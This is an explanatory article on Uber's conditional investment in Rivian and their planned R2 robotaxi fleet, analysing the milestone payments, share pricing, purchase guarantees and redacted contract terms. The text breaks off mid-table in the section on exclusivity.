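# Uber's investment of up to $1.25 billion in Rivian and the planned R2 robotaxi fleet

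## The agreement of March 2026 and the two companies

On 19 March 2026, the American ride-hailing company Uber and the American electric-vehicle maker Rivian announced an agreement to build a fleet of robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver. They had signed the contracts the day before. Uber may invest up to $1.25 billion in Rivian and plans to buy driverless versions of the R2, Rivian's mid-size electric SUV, for use on its app from 2028. In *Uber will operate its own robotaxis again*, Mathews (2026) noted on the day of the announcement that Rivian had not yet finished the self-driving system or started producing the R2.

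Rivian and Uber announced the main terms in a joint press release, *Uber and Rivian Partner to Deploy up to 50,000 Fully Autonomous Robotaxis*. Uber will invest an initial $300 million once regulators approve. The other $950 million will follow in stages up to 2031 if Rivian's self-driving work meets certain targets by set dates. Uber or its fleet partners (companies that buy, lease or service robotaxis on Uber's behalf) expect to buy 10,000 R2 robotaxis, with up to 40,000 more from 2030. Service should begin in San Francisco and Miami in 2028 and reach 25 cities in the United States, Canada and Europe by the end of 2031.

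Most of these figures are maximums or targets. The Associated Press headline, *Uber is betting $1.25 billion on Rivian to build a fleet* (Chapman, 2026), presents the maximum investment as already committed, although the story's first sentence includes the words "up to". Service in the 25 cities depends on Rivian meeting every target, and even then the companies project only "thousands" of cars in service by the end of 2031.

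The 40,000 further cars are even less certain. The summary at the top of the press release describes an option to purchase them, which would normally let the holder insist on the sale, but the body describes only an option to negotiate their purchase. Rivian's *Master Framework Agreement* (2026) supports the latter, since it lets the second batch go ahead only if the two companies agree on a price.

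### Uber and Rivian

Uber runs a marketplace that matches passengers who request rides in its app with drivers, who usually supply the car. Uber collects the fare and keeps a share. It also arranges deliveries of meals and groceries. The company started in 2010 and had handled more than 72 billion trips by the time of the announcement. In the third quarter of 2026, customers booked $59.8 billion of rides, deliveries and other services, of which Uber recorded $14.8 billion as revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). Most of the difference goes to drivers, couriers, restaurants and shops. About 215 million people used the platform each month.

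For years Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, insisted that Uber was an "asset-light" business that owned no cars. The company sold its self-driving unit in 2020, then signed agreements with nearly every large robotaxi developer, including Waymo, Motional and WeRide. Under those agreements, Mathews writes, the developers own and operate the cars and Uber brings the customers. Uber first departed from this approach in 2025, when it agreed to buy and deploy up to 20,000 cars from the electric-vehicle maker Lucid. The Rivian agreement follows the same pattern as the Lucid one.

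Rivian is a far smaller company. It sells a luxury pickup truck, a full-size SUV and a delivery van in the United States and Canada, and it develops vehicle electronics and software in a joint venture with Volkswagen. Rivian delivered just over 42,000 vehicles in 2025, according to Morningstar's *Rivian Automotive Inc*. An order for 10,000 robotaxis equals nearly a quarter of that total, and 50,000 would exceed it. The R2 has since raised the company's output. Rivian delivered 19,248 vehicles in the third quarter of 2026 and kept its full-year forecast of 65,000 to 70,000, as reported by 雷 (2026) in *电动汽车Rivian第三季营收22亿美元*.

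Rivian also writes its own driving software and has designed its own chip, the RAP1, to run it. Khosrowshahi gave this as his main reason for the agreement. In the companies' press release, he praised Rivian for designing the vehicle, computer and software together and for controlling their manufacture in the United States. He also cited its data from a growing number of privately owned cars and its experience with commercial fleets. He said these strengths gave Uber "conviction to set these ambitious but achievable targets". RJ Scaringe, Rivian's founder and chief executive, said the partnership would "help accelerate our path to level 4 autonomy", the level at which a car needs no human driver within set conditions.

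These are sales statements, and Scaringe implicitly concedes that Rivian had not yet reached its goal. The contract's opening lines likewise describe a driving system that Rivian "intends to develop". Money is probably part of the explanation, though neither man mentioned it. On the day of the announcement, Rivian disclosed in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a form that companies listed in the United States use to report major events, that it no longer expected positive adjusted EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and certain other items) in 2027. It attributed the change to higher spending on self-driving research. Mathews suggests that Rivian may in effect be using Uber's orders and cash to help finance that work.

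### The parts of a robotaxi service

A robotaxi service needs a car, a driving system, a booking platform and a fleet operator. The driving system is the sensors, computer and software that replace the driver. The booking platform receives requests, sets fares and sends out cars. The fleet operator charges, cleans, repairs and parks the cars, and deals with any that get stuck. In an ordinary Uber ride, the driver does nearly all of the fleet operator's work unpaid, which is why it is easy to overlook.

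The Rivian agreement divides these parts between two companies. Uber's arrangement with Lucid involves a third, Nuro, which develops self-driving systems for other companies' vehicles. That project is further along. The partners began testing driverless rides in San Francisco in November 2026, according to *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (Moon, 2026).

| Part | R2 robotaxi | Lucid robotaxi |
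|---|---|---|
| Car | Rivian | Lucid |
| Driving system | Rivian | Nuro |
| Booking platform | Uber | Uber |
| Fleet operator | Uber or a fleet partner, after Rivian hands over some early duties | Uber or a fleet partner |

A trip in Miami would run roughly as follows. The passenger opens Uber's app and sees a price, which Uber alone sets. Uber's platform sends the request to an R2 through a programming interface, a set of rules for exchanging messages between programs. Rivian's software drives the car to the passenger and then to the destination. The car then takes another request or returns to a depot, where staff from Uber or a fleet partner look after it.

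Uber or the fleet partner buys each R2 robotaxi from Rivian, then pays Rivian a recurring "automated driver" fee for the software and its updates. The contract keeps this fee schedule in force for the life of each car in the first batch. The fee amount is not public.

Rivian supplies both the car and the driving system, an integration that Khosrowshahi praised. This should make the two easier to fit together, but it also concentrates the risk. Lucid and Nuro can fall behind separately, whereas a delay in Rivian's software delays the whole R2 robotaxi, even if the cars are finished.

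### What "fully autonomous" means

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0, which has no sustained automation of steering or speed, to Level 5, in which the car can drive itself anywhere a human could. The middle levels differ more in what the person inside still has to do than in how well the car drives.

At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human supervises and remains responsible. Rivian's Universal Hands-Free is a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but they must keep watching the road. Electrek (2025) reported that the feature covers more than 3.5 million miles of road in the United States and Canada.

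Level 3 also permits that in certain conditions. The system then does all the driving, but the person in the driver's seat must take over when it signals. Drive Pilot, which Mercedes-Benz began selling in Germany in 2022, works like this in motorway traffic. A driver can watch a film while it is active but must stay awake.

A Level 4 system does all the driving within its operating domain, which is the set of roads, areas, speeds and weather it was designed for. If something fails, the system brings the car to safety itself. Nobody on board has to be able to drive, or even be awake. *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Broderick, 2026) reports that Uber customers in Las Vegas can now ride in such cars, run by Hyundai's subsidiary Motional.

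If thick fog on a motorway stops the sensors from detecting far enough ahead, the driver of a Level 2 car, who is already watching the road, takes the wheel. A Level 3 car sounds a warning, and the driver, who may be watching a film, has some seconds to take control. A Level 4 car has to slow down, find a safe place and stop without help from its passengers. Of the three, only Level 4 works with an empty driver's seat, so a robotaxi service needs it.

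Rivian's contract defines an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive without a person's active control or monitoring and that meets Level 4 or 5 of the SAE standard, but it does not oblige Rivian to provide Level 5. The press release uses the words "fully autonomous" throughout, but under the contract the cars do not have to be able to drive everywhere. An R2 that drives reliably around central San Francisco but will not drive into the mountains in a snowstorm still counts as autonomous. It is harder to tell how large the operating domain must be, because Rivian removed most of the contract's separate definition of "Level 4" from the public copy.

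### From first contact to signed contracts

The public record of the negotiations is thin, but it gives four dates.

- **8 October 2025:** a mutual confidentiality agreement between Uber and Rivian takes effect.
- **11 December 2025:** Rivian holds its first Autonomy and AI Day, where it presents the RAP1 chip and its plans for self-driving.
- **18 March 2026:** the companies sign the contracts.
- **19 March 2026:** they announce the agreement, and Rivian files the contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator.

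At the December event, Rivian talked mostly about cars for private buyers. It introduced Autonomy+, a driver-assistance package at $2,500 or $49.99 a month, and hinted at later features that would let owners look away from the road and eventually leave the driving to the car. Level 4 was a longer-term goal, according to Claims Journal's *Rivian Debuts Custom Self-Driving Chip, $2,500 Driver-Assistance Package* (2025), which also reported that Rivian's shares fell about 8% that afternoon. Robotaxis were still a "maybe" in the headline of Grzelewski's *Rivian CEO says the EV maker's new large driving model* (2025). By then, Rivian and Uber had been free to exchange confidential information for nine weeks under an agreement dated October. Companies routinely sign such agreements and many don't result in a deal, so this one shows little more than that the two companies were in contact. The contracts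 came a little over five months after the October agreement.

The deal consists of three agreements. Under the first, Rivian's *Subscription Agreement* (2026), the Uber subsidiary SMB Holding Corporation buys Rivian shares in up to five payments. The Master Framework Agreement, which has an initial term of ten years, governs purchases, exclusivity and the operation of the cars on Uber's platform. The Vehicle Production Agreement governs the design, manufacture, ordering and pricing of the robotaxis.

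According to Rivian's 8-K, the Vehicle Production Agreement lasts no longer than the Master Framework Agreement, and if the Master Framework Agreement ends, either side may terminate the Subscription Agreement. A collapse of the robotaxi project could therefore stop any investment that Uber had not yet made.

Uber and Rivian must complete further agreements before the robotaxis can carry passengers. For each launch they must negotiate a Deployment Plan, which names the market and sets out who owns or leases the cars, how well the cars must perform and which safety standards apply. Separate agreements cover vehicle purchases, spare parts and warranty service. The March 2026 agreement requires the companies to negotiate Deployment Plans in good faith, but it does not contain a finished plan for San Francisco or Miami.

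Rivian redacted many passages from the filed contracts. American securities rules allow this when the information is not material to investors and the company treats it as private. The public text omits the length of Uber's exclusivity and most of each company's operating duties. The Subscription Agreement shows the amount of the first payment, $300 million, but not the amounts of the next four.

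## The investment and the conditions on each payment

Uber committed the first $300 million when it signed, subject to regulatory approval, according to its law firm, Cooley (2026). The other $950 million depends on four milestones, each of which triggers a payment if Rivian meets it by a set date. If Rivian misses a date, it can still receive that payment only if Uber chooses to allow more time, as far as the public text shows.

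SMB Holding Corporation, the buyer under Rivian's Subscription Agreement, may have little cash of its own, so Uber also signed parts of the contract and must give SMB the money for every payment that falls due. If SMB refuses to buy, Rivian can seek an order compelling the purchase instead of settling for damages. SMB may not deduct anything it thinks Rivian owes under the other contracts, for example over faulty cars. Uber must fund the conditional payments if their conditions are met, and it has no right to withdraw just because it no longer wants to own Rivian shares.

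### From a result to a payment

Milestone 1 seems to have required no technical achievement. SMB had to pay five business days after the companies obtained antitrust clearance and satisfied the other closing conditions. The payment did not require Rivian to certify anything or Uber to check anything. The share price was set at signing.

The clearance comes under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, a US law that requires companies to report large share purchases to the authorities and wait before completing them. Uber and Rivian agreed to aim to file within 20 business days of signing, by mid-April 2026, and to split the filing fees. If they disagreed about how to handle the regulators, Uber would decide. Neither company had to sell a business or accept restrictions to win approval. The same rules apply to any later payment that needs a fresh clearance.

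Milestones 2 to 5 follow a longer procedure:

1. Rivian determines that it has met the milestone. The date matters because it also fixes the share price.
2. Rivian sends SMB a written notice that certifies the result and states the date.
3. SMB checks the result. Rivian must provide the information and access that SMB reasonably requests, but it may hold back some material, including highly confidential and competitively sensitive information.
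4. If SMB is reasonably satisfied, it sends Rivian a confirmation.
5. SMB pays and Rivian issues the shares five business days after the confirmation, provided that every other condition is in place.

The third step could cause friction because the best evidence about a driving system may be the data its developer least wants to share, and Uber also works with Rivian's competitors.

The other conditions concern Rivian's legal and financial health. For instance, Rivian must still be solvent and in compliance with stock exchange rules, although it may fix a breach and then collect the money. Uber could refuse to pay if Rivian could not pay its debts, even if Rivian had passed every driving test, but weak sales alone would not be grounds for refusal. In March 2026, Rivian promised that nothing had seriously harmed its business since the end of 2025, but it does not have to renew that promise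 at each payment.

### How many shares the money buys

The contract fixes the dollar amount of each payment, not the number of shares. The number of shares SMB receives is the payment divided by an average of Rivian's recent share price, rounded up to a whole number.

The formula first calculates an average price for each trading day, weighting each trade's price by the number of shares traded. If one million shares trade at $14 and three million at $16, the day's figure is $15.50, whereas a simple average of the two prices would be $15. The formula then takes the simple average of the daily figures over 30 consecutive trading days, which makes it hard for one volatile day or one large trade to move the price much.

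For Milestone 1, the 30 days ended on 17 March 2026, the day before signing, so the price excludes any effect of the announcement on the shares. Rivian's 8-K gives this formula but no dollar figure. If the average was about $15.35, SMB's $300 million bought roughly 19.5 million shares. Those shares would have been worth about $394 million at $20.14, the 6 July closing price given in Rivian's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026), and about $265 million at $13.54, the mid-November price according to 雷.

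For later milestones, the 30-day averaging period ends on the last trading day before Rivian meets the milestone. Investors will usually learn of the milestone afterwards, since neither company may announce it without the other's consent unless the law or stock exchange rules require it. The price Uber pays therefore mostly doesn't reflect the good news. Because that price is an average, Uber also pays less than the current price if the shares have been rising for a month, and more if they have been falling.

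A lower share price means more dilution for Rivian's other shareholders, because the new shares leave each existing share representing a smaller percentage of the company. Rivian had about 1.44 billion Class A shares after a public share sale in July 2026, according to Electrek, which took the count from the company's prospectus. The table below starts from that count, on the assumption that it already includes 19.5 million shares for Uber, and applies the same price to all four remaining payments.

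| Average share price | Shares bought for $950 million | Dilution of existing holders | Uber's total stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 95.0 million | 6.2% | 7.5% |
| $15.35 | 61.9 million | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| $30 | 31.7 million | 2.2% | 3.5% |

An investor who owned 1% of Rivian before the four payments would own 0.94% after them if the shares were priced at $10, and 0.98% at $30. Each payment will have its own price, however, and Rivian may issue other shares in the meantime. The July sale alone diluted holders by roughly 6%, according to Electrek. At $15.35 a share, all of Uber's remaining purchases together would dilute them by less than that.

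These are modest stakes. Volkswagen, which has also invested in Rivian in stages, reported holding 15.9% of the Class A shares.

### Warrants and the ownership limit

For every payment except the first, SMB can take pre-funded warrants instead of shares. A pre-funded warrant is a right to receive a share later, with nearly the whole price paid in advance. Here the remaining price is a tenth of a cent per share. If SMB made a $250 million payment and took only warrants, at an average price of $13.54, it would receive about 18.5 million warrants and owe about $18,500 more to turn them all into shares. The warrants do not expire until SMB has used them all.

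Economically, then, a warrant is almost the same as a share, but it normally carries no vote until its holder exercises it. An investor can therefore put in money without immediately raising its shareholding, which can help with rules that apply above a certain shareholding, including antitrust filing rules.

SMB may not exercise the warrants if doing so would take its holding above a set percentage of Rivian's shares, which can be no higher than 19.99%. At 20%, Nasdaq's rules may require a company's shareholders to vote before it issues the stock. The Subscription Agreement separately makes any such vote a condition of payment.

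The cap is unlikely to matter near recent prices. Based on the share count above, Uber would reach 19.99% only if the remaining $950 million bought about 333 million shares, at an average price of about $2.85. At that price, Rivian's solvency would probably be a more urgent concern than the cap.

Uber can also sell its shares. After any payment, SMB may require Rivian to register SMB's shares for resale to the public, and Rivian then has 20 days to file the paperwork. Rivian may postpone this in some circumstances, but its right to do so is narrower in the 60 days after it reports a milestone if the next purchase would require a new antitrust filing from Uber. The agreement evidently allows for the possibility that Uber will sell some shares first to avoid that filing. Uber's stake at the end of the programme could therefore be well below the figures in the table, even if it makes every payment.

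### What Rivian may spend the money on

Rivian must use Uber's investment to develop Level 4 driving software and hardware and to build them into its vehicles, "including for robotaxi applications". The word "including" means that Rivian can also spend the money on a Level 4 system for privately owned cars, which is a broader use than the announcement might suggest, but not on a factory for ordinary R2s. The restriction still applies if the contract ends early.

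In practice, the clause may constrain Rivian very little. Suppose Rivian had planned to spend $500 million of its own cash on Level 4 development. It could spend Uber's $300 million on that work, move $300 million of its own money to the factory, and comply fully without changing its total spending on self-driving. The clause doesn't require a separate bank account or a larger development budget. It would constrain Rivian only if the company cut its Level 4 spending below the amount Uber had invested. The first payment is also small relative to Rivian's overall cash needs. In the first nine months of 2026, Rivian spent $3.05 billion more cash than it received, about ten times that payment.

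### The undisclosed tests

Rivian left Exhibit A, which defines the five milestones and their deadlines, out of the public filing. It also blacked out the sizes of the later payments, the time it has to report a milestone, and the time Uber has to check one. Several other redactions affect how the contract would work if something went wrong: a sentence directly after the description of Uber's confirmation, some words about changing a deadline, the first listed ground for termination, and an entire clause near the end, including its title.

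The best public clue to the tests is Rivian's statement in the 8-K that "certain" milestones require "the fulfillment of proven autonomy quality". At least some of the money therefore depends on demonstrated driving performance, so a presentation or a finished prototype should not be enough for those payments. The wording also implies that other milestones may depend on something else, perhaps a production target, a permit or a launch. Cooley's announcement refers to "autonomous performance milestones" without this distinction. Rivian's wording deserves more weight because it comes from a securities filing that describes the contract's terms, but only Exhibit A could confirm what each milestone requires.

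The phrase doesn't specify how well the system has to drive. The test could be 100,000 miles with a safety driver who rarely has to intervene, or a month of carrying passengers around San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. The second test is far harder, and passing it would be much stronger evidence of readiness for a 2028 launch. The public record does not show which of these the real tests resemble, who runs them, or whether they take place on public roads.

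Scaringe declined to give the criteria for any of the payments, according to *Rivian says it's on track for $250 million Uber funding by year-end* (Sriram and Roy, 2026). Outsiders can therefore treat a payment as evidence that Rivian satisfied Uber, which has its own money at stake and information that the public lacks, but they cannot infer a level of safety from it.

### A late result and a disputed result

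Suppose the deadline for Milestone 2 is 31 December 2026, an invented date, and Rivian's software passes the test on 20 January 2027. Under the public wording, Uber owes nothing for that milestone. The companies can agree in writing on a new deadline, and Uber can waive a condition, but Uber does not have to do either. It could ask for something in return, such as a better price on cars. The blacked-out text about changing deadlines might give Rivian some leeway, such as extra time when a regulator causes the delay.

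It is also unclear how a missed deadline would affect the rest of the programme. The contract gives each milestone its own deadline and payment, which suggests Rivian could miss one and still earn the next. However, the hidden ground for termination might let Uber leave after a serious delay.

A late payment does not necessarily mean that Rivian missed a deadline. If Rivian passed the test on 20 December, it would have met the hypothetical deadline, even if Uber's checks delayed the payment until the new year.

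Uber might reject a result that Rivian certified on time, for example because the software met the target only after Rivian excluded several safety-driver interventions that Uber thinks should count. The objection must be reasonable, so Uber cannot withhold confirmation merely because Rivian's shares now look like a bad investment. Either company can then send a formal notice of dispute. They have 30 days to settle it, and either can ask for a meeting of the two chief executives within the first ten days. If they fail to settle, the case goes to binding arbitration in San Francisco under JAMS, a private arbitration service, and the loser pays the winner's reasonable legal costs. The blacked-out sentence after the confirmation step may add a quicker route, such as a repeat test or an outside expert.

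Rivian probably wouldn't receive the money during the arbitration, because the five-day payment period starts only when Uber gives its confirmation. The arbitration is confidential, so investors might see only an unexplained delay.

The pricing formula uses the average share price before the milestone, even if such a dispute delays the payment. For example, a $250 million payment at an average price of $15 entitles Uber to 16.7 million shares. If an arbitrator finds a year later that Rivian did meet the milestone on the date it certified, Uber still pays $250 million for those shares, which would be worth $417 million if the price had risen to $25 or $133 million if it had fallen to $8. Uber therefore has a stronger incentive to contest a doubtful result when Rivian's shares are falling, which is also when Rivian is likely to need the cash most.

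### What Uber has paid so far

Uber almost certainly made the first payment, of $300 million, in the second quarter of 2026. In its first-quarter results, Rivian forecast that it would receive this payment in the second quarter and another $250 million from Uber later in the year. Electrek's *Rivian (RIVN) Q2 2026 earnings* (2026) listed only the $250 million as still to come.

Rivian's cash balance suggests that Uber's $300 million arrived between April and June. Rivian's cash and short-term investments rose from $4.83 billion at the end of March to $5.31 billion at the end of June, although its free cash flow (the cash its business generates after investment in plant and equipment) was minus $849 million in that quarter. About $1.33 billion must therefore have come from elsewhere. Volkswagen invested $1 billion on 30 April, and Uber's $300 million would account for nearly all of the rest.

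The same calculation suggests that no further payment came in the third quarter. Rivian started with $5.31 billion, had negative free cash flow of $1.12 billion and raised about $1.32 billion from its July share sale, after the underwriters' fee. That leaves about $5.5 billion, which matches the balance 雷 reports for the end of September. An extra $250 million would have brought the balance to about $5.75 billion.

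| Milestone | Amount | Condition | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 million | Signing and regulatory approval | Almost certainly paid in the second quarter |
| Next payment, presumably Milestone 2 | $250 million | An undisclosed self-driving milestone | No sign of payment |
| Remaining three | $700 million in total | Undisclosed | No sign of payment |

If the expected $250 million is one whole payment, as Sriram and Roy's report indicates, $700 million would remain after it. On 29 October, Scaringe told them he was "very confident" that Rivian would reach the necessary milestone before the end of the year. Longport's *RIVN (Trans): R2 conversion above expectations; Q4 is the real test*, a set of notes on Rivian's second-quarter results call, also puts the next Uber milestone at the end of 2026. According to the same notes, Rivian plans to introduce its third-generation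 platform, the new self-driving hardware built around the RAP1 chip, at about that time. The milestone and the hardware launch could be connected, but neither company has confirmed that Uber's payment depends on the hardware.

Scaringe's forecast was for the milestone, which comes before the payment. If Rivian reaches the milestone in the last days of December, Uber will pay in 2027, because payment follows Uber's verification and a further five business days.

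## How many cars Uber has promised to buy

Uber's investment buys shares in Rivian, and its commitment to buy cars is separate, in section 3.11 of the Master Framework Agreement. That commitment covers more cars than the press release mentions, but each part depends on conditions that Rivian had not yet met when the companies signed.

The published numbers mix orders, conditional guarantees, options and forecasts. An order commits the buyer to particular cars at a set price. A conditional guarantee obliges the buyer to place orders once the seller has met certain conditions. An option gives the buyer the right, but not the obligation, to buy. A forecast describes what a company expects and doesn't bind it.

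| Published figure | Where it appears | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 robotaxis | Press release | Forecast |
| Up to 40,000 more | Press release, summary | Option to purchase |
| Up to 40,000 more | Press release, body | Option to negotiate, with no right to buy |
| Undisclosed number of R2s | Master Framework Agreement | Conditional guarantee |
| 10,000 robotaxis (Phase 1) | Master Framework Agreement | Conditional guarantee |
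| At least 40,000 robotaxis (Phase 2) | Master Framework Agreement | Conditional guarantee that also needs an agreed price |

None of these figures is an order.

### Where the press release and the contract differ

The contract commits Uber to buying the first 10,000 cars more firmly than the press release does. In the release, Rivian and Uber said only that they expected the purchase, and they listed the total purchase among the forward-looking statements that might not come true. Under the contract, Uber "will be required to purchase" the cars if Rivian meets the conditions. Bloomberg Government's *Uber to Invest Up to $1.25 Billion in Rivian in Robotaxi Bet* (2026) reported that Uber or its fleet partners "will buy" them, which is close to the contract's wording but leaves out the conditions.

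For the other 40,000, the press release gives a maximum and the contract gives a minimum. The purchase of these cars still depends on an agreed price, even though Section 3.11 begins with a promise that Uber "will purchase an additional fifty thousand" robotaxis. Mathews's report of an option to scale to 50,000 therefore goes further than the public text supports.

A separate clause resembles an option because it gives Uber the right to buy robotaxis that Rivian produces. The quantity is redacted and could be a fixed number, a percentage or all of them. The clause's unredacted text does not state the missing Phase 2 price.

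### R2s that could become robotaxis

The press release omits what may be the first cars Uber has to buy. Under the "R2 Purchase Guarantee", Uber will buy up to a redacted number of R2s by a redacted date, once Rivian meets a redacted condition. These cars must have hardware and a driving system capable of Level 4, so that Rivian or Uber can later convert them into robotaxis. The 50,000 robotaxis are "additional" to these R2s, so Uber would buy more than 50,000 vehicles if every stage went ahead.

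The words "up to" are odd in a guarantee because they set a maximum. If the redacted number were 1,000, they could mean only that Rivian cannot make Uber take more than 1,000 cars. The redacted passages may set a minimum.

Uber could presumably use these R2s with a person at the wheel until the software is ready. If Rivian never reached Level 4, Uber would be left with a fleet of cars that need drivers. The public text does not show who would pay to convert them or whether a converted R2 would count towards the 10,000 robotaxis, although the word "additional" suggests it would not.

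The first R2s Rivian sold would probably not qualify. They lack the third-generation platform that the robotaxi programme depends on, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Rivian strike $1.25bn robotaxi deal*. At the end of September, Lambert (2026) reported in *Rivian* that R2s with lidar and the RAP1 computer would go to employees in late 2026 and to customers in 2027. Uber is therefore unlikely to receive many suitable cars before 2027.

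### The two phases

In Phase 1, Uber must buy 10,000 robotaxis over a redacted period after Rivian meets a redacted condition. That condition may be one of the investment milestones. The Master Framework Agreement defines those milestones by number, but its unredacted text uses only Milestone 4, after which Rivian must make reasonable efforts to ensure that its cars are fit for import and use in their markets. The companies would hardly have needed a general definition for that clause alone, so the redacted text probably refers to milestones too.

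For Phase 2, the companies must agree on a price and a minimum volume of at least 40,000 cars. They also expect a minimum number of purchases each year, but Rivian redacted the figure. If Phase 2 ran from the start of 2030 to the end of the contract's initial term in March 2036, 40,000 cars would average roughly 6,400 a year.

If Uber buys more cars than required in one year, the extra cars reduce its requirement for the following years, but not the total. For example, if the yearly minimum were 8,000 and Uber bought 10,000 in the first year, it would have to buy only 6,000 in the second.

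According to Rivian's summary in its *Form 8-K* (2026), the companies must agree on the Phase 2 price within one year of a specified milestone that involves "proven autonomy quality". If they miss the deadline, a "Phase 2 Nullification Event" occurs. The definition of that event should be in the Vehicle Production Agreement, but the public copy in the 8-K has no readable definition. One blacked-out definition falls alphabetically between "Personnel" and "Recall", where a term beginning with "Phase 2" would fit. Rivian also blacked out all four clauses on the consequences.

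### Exceptions and delays

Seven exceptions can limit Uber's duty to buy, and Rivian redacted every one. According to the visible introduction, the companies assess each exception for a given "Forecast Window", apparently a period covered by one of Uber's purchase forecasts. An exception might excuse Uber from buying cars in one period without cancelling the whole guarantee. Purchase contracts often contain exceptions for late deliveries, safety defects or lost permits, but nothing in the public text confirms that these are among the seven. Depending on how broad the exceptions are, the guarantee could be nearly firm or Uber could avoid most purchases.

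A visible clause covers delays for which Rivian is broadly responsible, including manufacturing and supply problems, unforeseen safety issues and, less obviously, regulatory delays. If such a delay prevents Uber from buying enough cars, the companies must discuss in good faith whether to extend, defer or change the purchase schedule. Uber does not get an automatic extension. Any change needs a written agreement and the approval of a steering committee to which each company appoints two members.

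The guarantee also does not oblige Rivian to keep making the R2 for ten years. Rivian may end production of the ordinary R2 and, with it, the robotaxi, but it must give Uber notice and, if Uber asks, negotiate in good faith to continue. If Uber has not yet bought the guaranteed number, and Rivian can neither continue production nor find a suitable replacement without charging more, a redacted provision applies. The terms for sharing out scarce parts or factory capacity are also redacted. They could matter in 2028, because Rivian expects its Georgia plant to start production only late that year.

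### What Uber pays for each car

The price of each robotaxi is in Schedule B of the Vehicle Production Agreement, but the public copy omits that schedule. The definitions suggest that the price has two parts, one for the ordinary R2 and one for the "Robotaxi Upfits", which are the self-driving hardware and some redacted additions. Rivian pays for the tooling needed to build the cars, so it has to spend money before it knows how many Uber will buy.

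Uber has most-favoured-customer pricing for a redacted number of its first robotaxis. Under such a clause, a supplier must typically give one buyer any lower price it gives another. For example, using invented prices, if Rivian charged Uber $60,000 for a robotaxi and sold a comparable one to a hotel chain for $55,000, Uber could claim the lower price. Rivian redacted the wording that would show which sales count as comparable and whether Uber could get money back on cars it had already bought.

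Uber may also struggle to check whether it is getting the best price. The Vehicle Production Agreement requires Rivian to keep records on the robotaxi equipment but gives Uber no right to inspect records about Rivian's other customers. The Master Framework Agreement also excludes six redacted situations from the pricing protection.

Over time, the recurring software fee could matter more to Rivian than the discount does to Uber. If the fee were $500 a month per car, a figure invented for illustration, 10,000 robotaxis would bring Rivian $60 million a year, and the payments would continue after it delivered the last car. The public text does not show whether Uber pays by the month, mile or trip. Under that text, Rivian gets no share of passengers' fares, although the companies could add a "Fare Addendum" to a later Deployment Plan.

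The existing fee schedule also covers the convertible R2s, but not Phase 2. The companies will therefore probably have to negotiate both the purchase price and the software fees for the other 40,000 cars, and an expensive subscription could offset a low purchase price.

### From a forecast to an order

The Vehicle Production Agreement contains a forecasting and ordering process, of which the public text shows only an outline:

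1. Uber gives Rivian a purchase forecast with the markets where it intends to use the cars, the number and timing of deliveries, and the applicable prices.
2. Uber or a fleet partner issues a purchase order.
3. Rivian builds the cars, then inspects and tests each one before it leaves the factory.
4. Rivian ships the cars with its latest driving software to a location in the market where they will operate, unless the companies agree on another place.

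The public filing does not show how a forecast becomes an order, which is the most important step. Rivian redacted the procedure for the robotaxi guarantee and left out the detailed purchase terms. A forecast of 2,000 cars for Miami might require Uber to buy all 2,000 or some fraction of them, or it might only help Rivian plan. The filing also omits how far ahead Uber must submit its forecasts and how much it can change them.

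A signed Deployment Plan can override the guarantee because it becomes part of the Master Framework Agreement and prevails if the two conflict. The companies could therefore change the purchase terms for a particular market without rewriting the main contract. An individual order cannot override the guarantee, because the agreement takes priority over orders.

### How the guarantee would work in practice

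If Rivian meets every condition on time, no exception applies and the companies agree on a Phase 2 price, Uber must buy the 10,000 robotaxis of Phase 1 and at least 40,000 in Phase 2, as well as any R2s due under the earlier guarantee. If Uber refused, Rivian could give notice of a serious breach and terminate the contract if Uber did not correct it within 90 days. Rivian could also seek damages in arbitration. The contract limits the damages that either company can claim, but Rivian redacted the limit and most of the exceptions to it. If the limit is low and applies to a refusal to buy, Uber could find it cheaper to pay damages than to buy thousands of cars it no longer wants.

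Uber's guarantee begins only when Rivian meets the Phase 1 condition, so if that happens in mid-2029 instead of mid-2028, Uber has no duty to buy Phase 1 robotaxis during the extra year. The visible text does not cancel the guarantee because of the delay, but a hidden exception or termination right might. If Rivian meets the condition on time and then falls a year behind in building the cars, the companies only have to discuss a new schedule, unless an exception applies. In both cases the ten-year contract keeps running, which leaves less time for Phase 2. The one-year limit for negotiating the Phase 2 price starts when Rivian reaches the relevant milestone, so reaching it late does not shorten the time to negotiate.

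Phase 1 could go well and the price talks could still fail. For example, Rivian might reach the relevant milestone on 1 June 2029, ask for $60,000 a car and reject Uber's offer of $50,000. If they still disagree a year later, Uber does not have to buy the 40,000 cars. California law, which governs the contract, can supply a reasonable price when a buyer and seller leave one open, but not when they intended to be bound only if they agreed on it. The wording about nullification strongly suggests that Uber and Rivian intended to be bound only if they agreed. Either company can therefore prevent Phase 2 by refusing to agree on a price, and by then both will know much more about how well the cars work and what competing robotaxis cost. Nothing in the public text suggests that the failure would cancel Phase 1. It could affect Uber's other rights, such as exclusivity, but the redactions make that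 unclear.

In the last case, a regulator suspends Rivian's permit in Miami after a crash. Rivian must tell Uber promptly and make reasonable efforts to regain the permit. Both companies may suspend their affected duties under the Miami Deployment Plan for a period whose length is redacted, but only as far as needed to avoid breaking the law. Uber must also make reasonable efforts to move the cars to other markets. The contract ties this duty to the suspension period for Uber's permits, not Rivian's, which is probably a drafting mistake.

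The purchase guarantee is in the Master Framework Agreement, not the Miami plan, so the suspension does not clearly release Uber from buying more cars. If a regulator suspended Uber's permit instead, the companies could also suspend affected duties under the Master Framework Agreement, but only as needed to avoid operating illegally. Buying a car and leaving it parked would not normally be illegal. Uber would have a stronger practical case for relief if regulators suspended the cars everywhere, because it would have nowhere to move them. But under the visible text, Uber would be entitled to little more than talks about a new schedule unless one of the seven exceptions applied.

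## Who may use the cars and which company is responsible for what

Uber's purchase guarantee comes with limits on what Rivian may do with the same technology elsewhere. "Exclusive" can refer to any of three restrictions, only two of which appear in the public text of the contracts.

| Restriction | Effect | Where it appears | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
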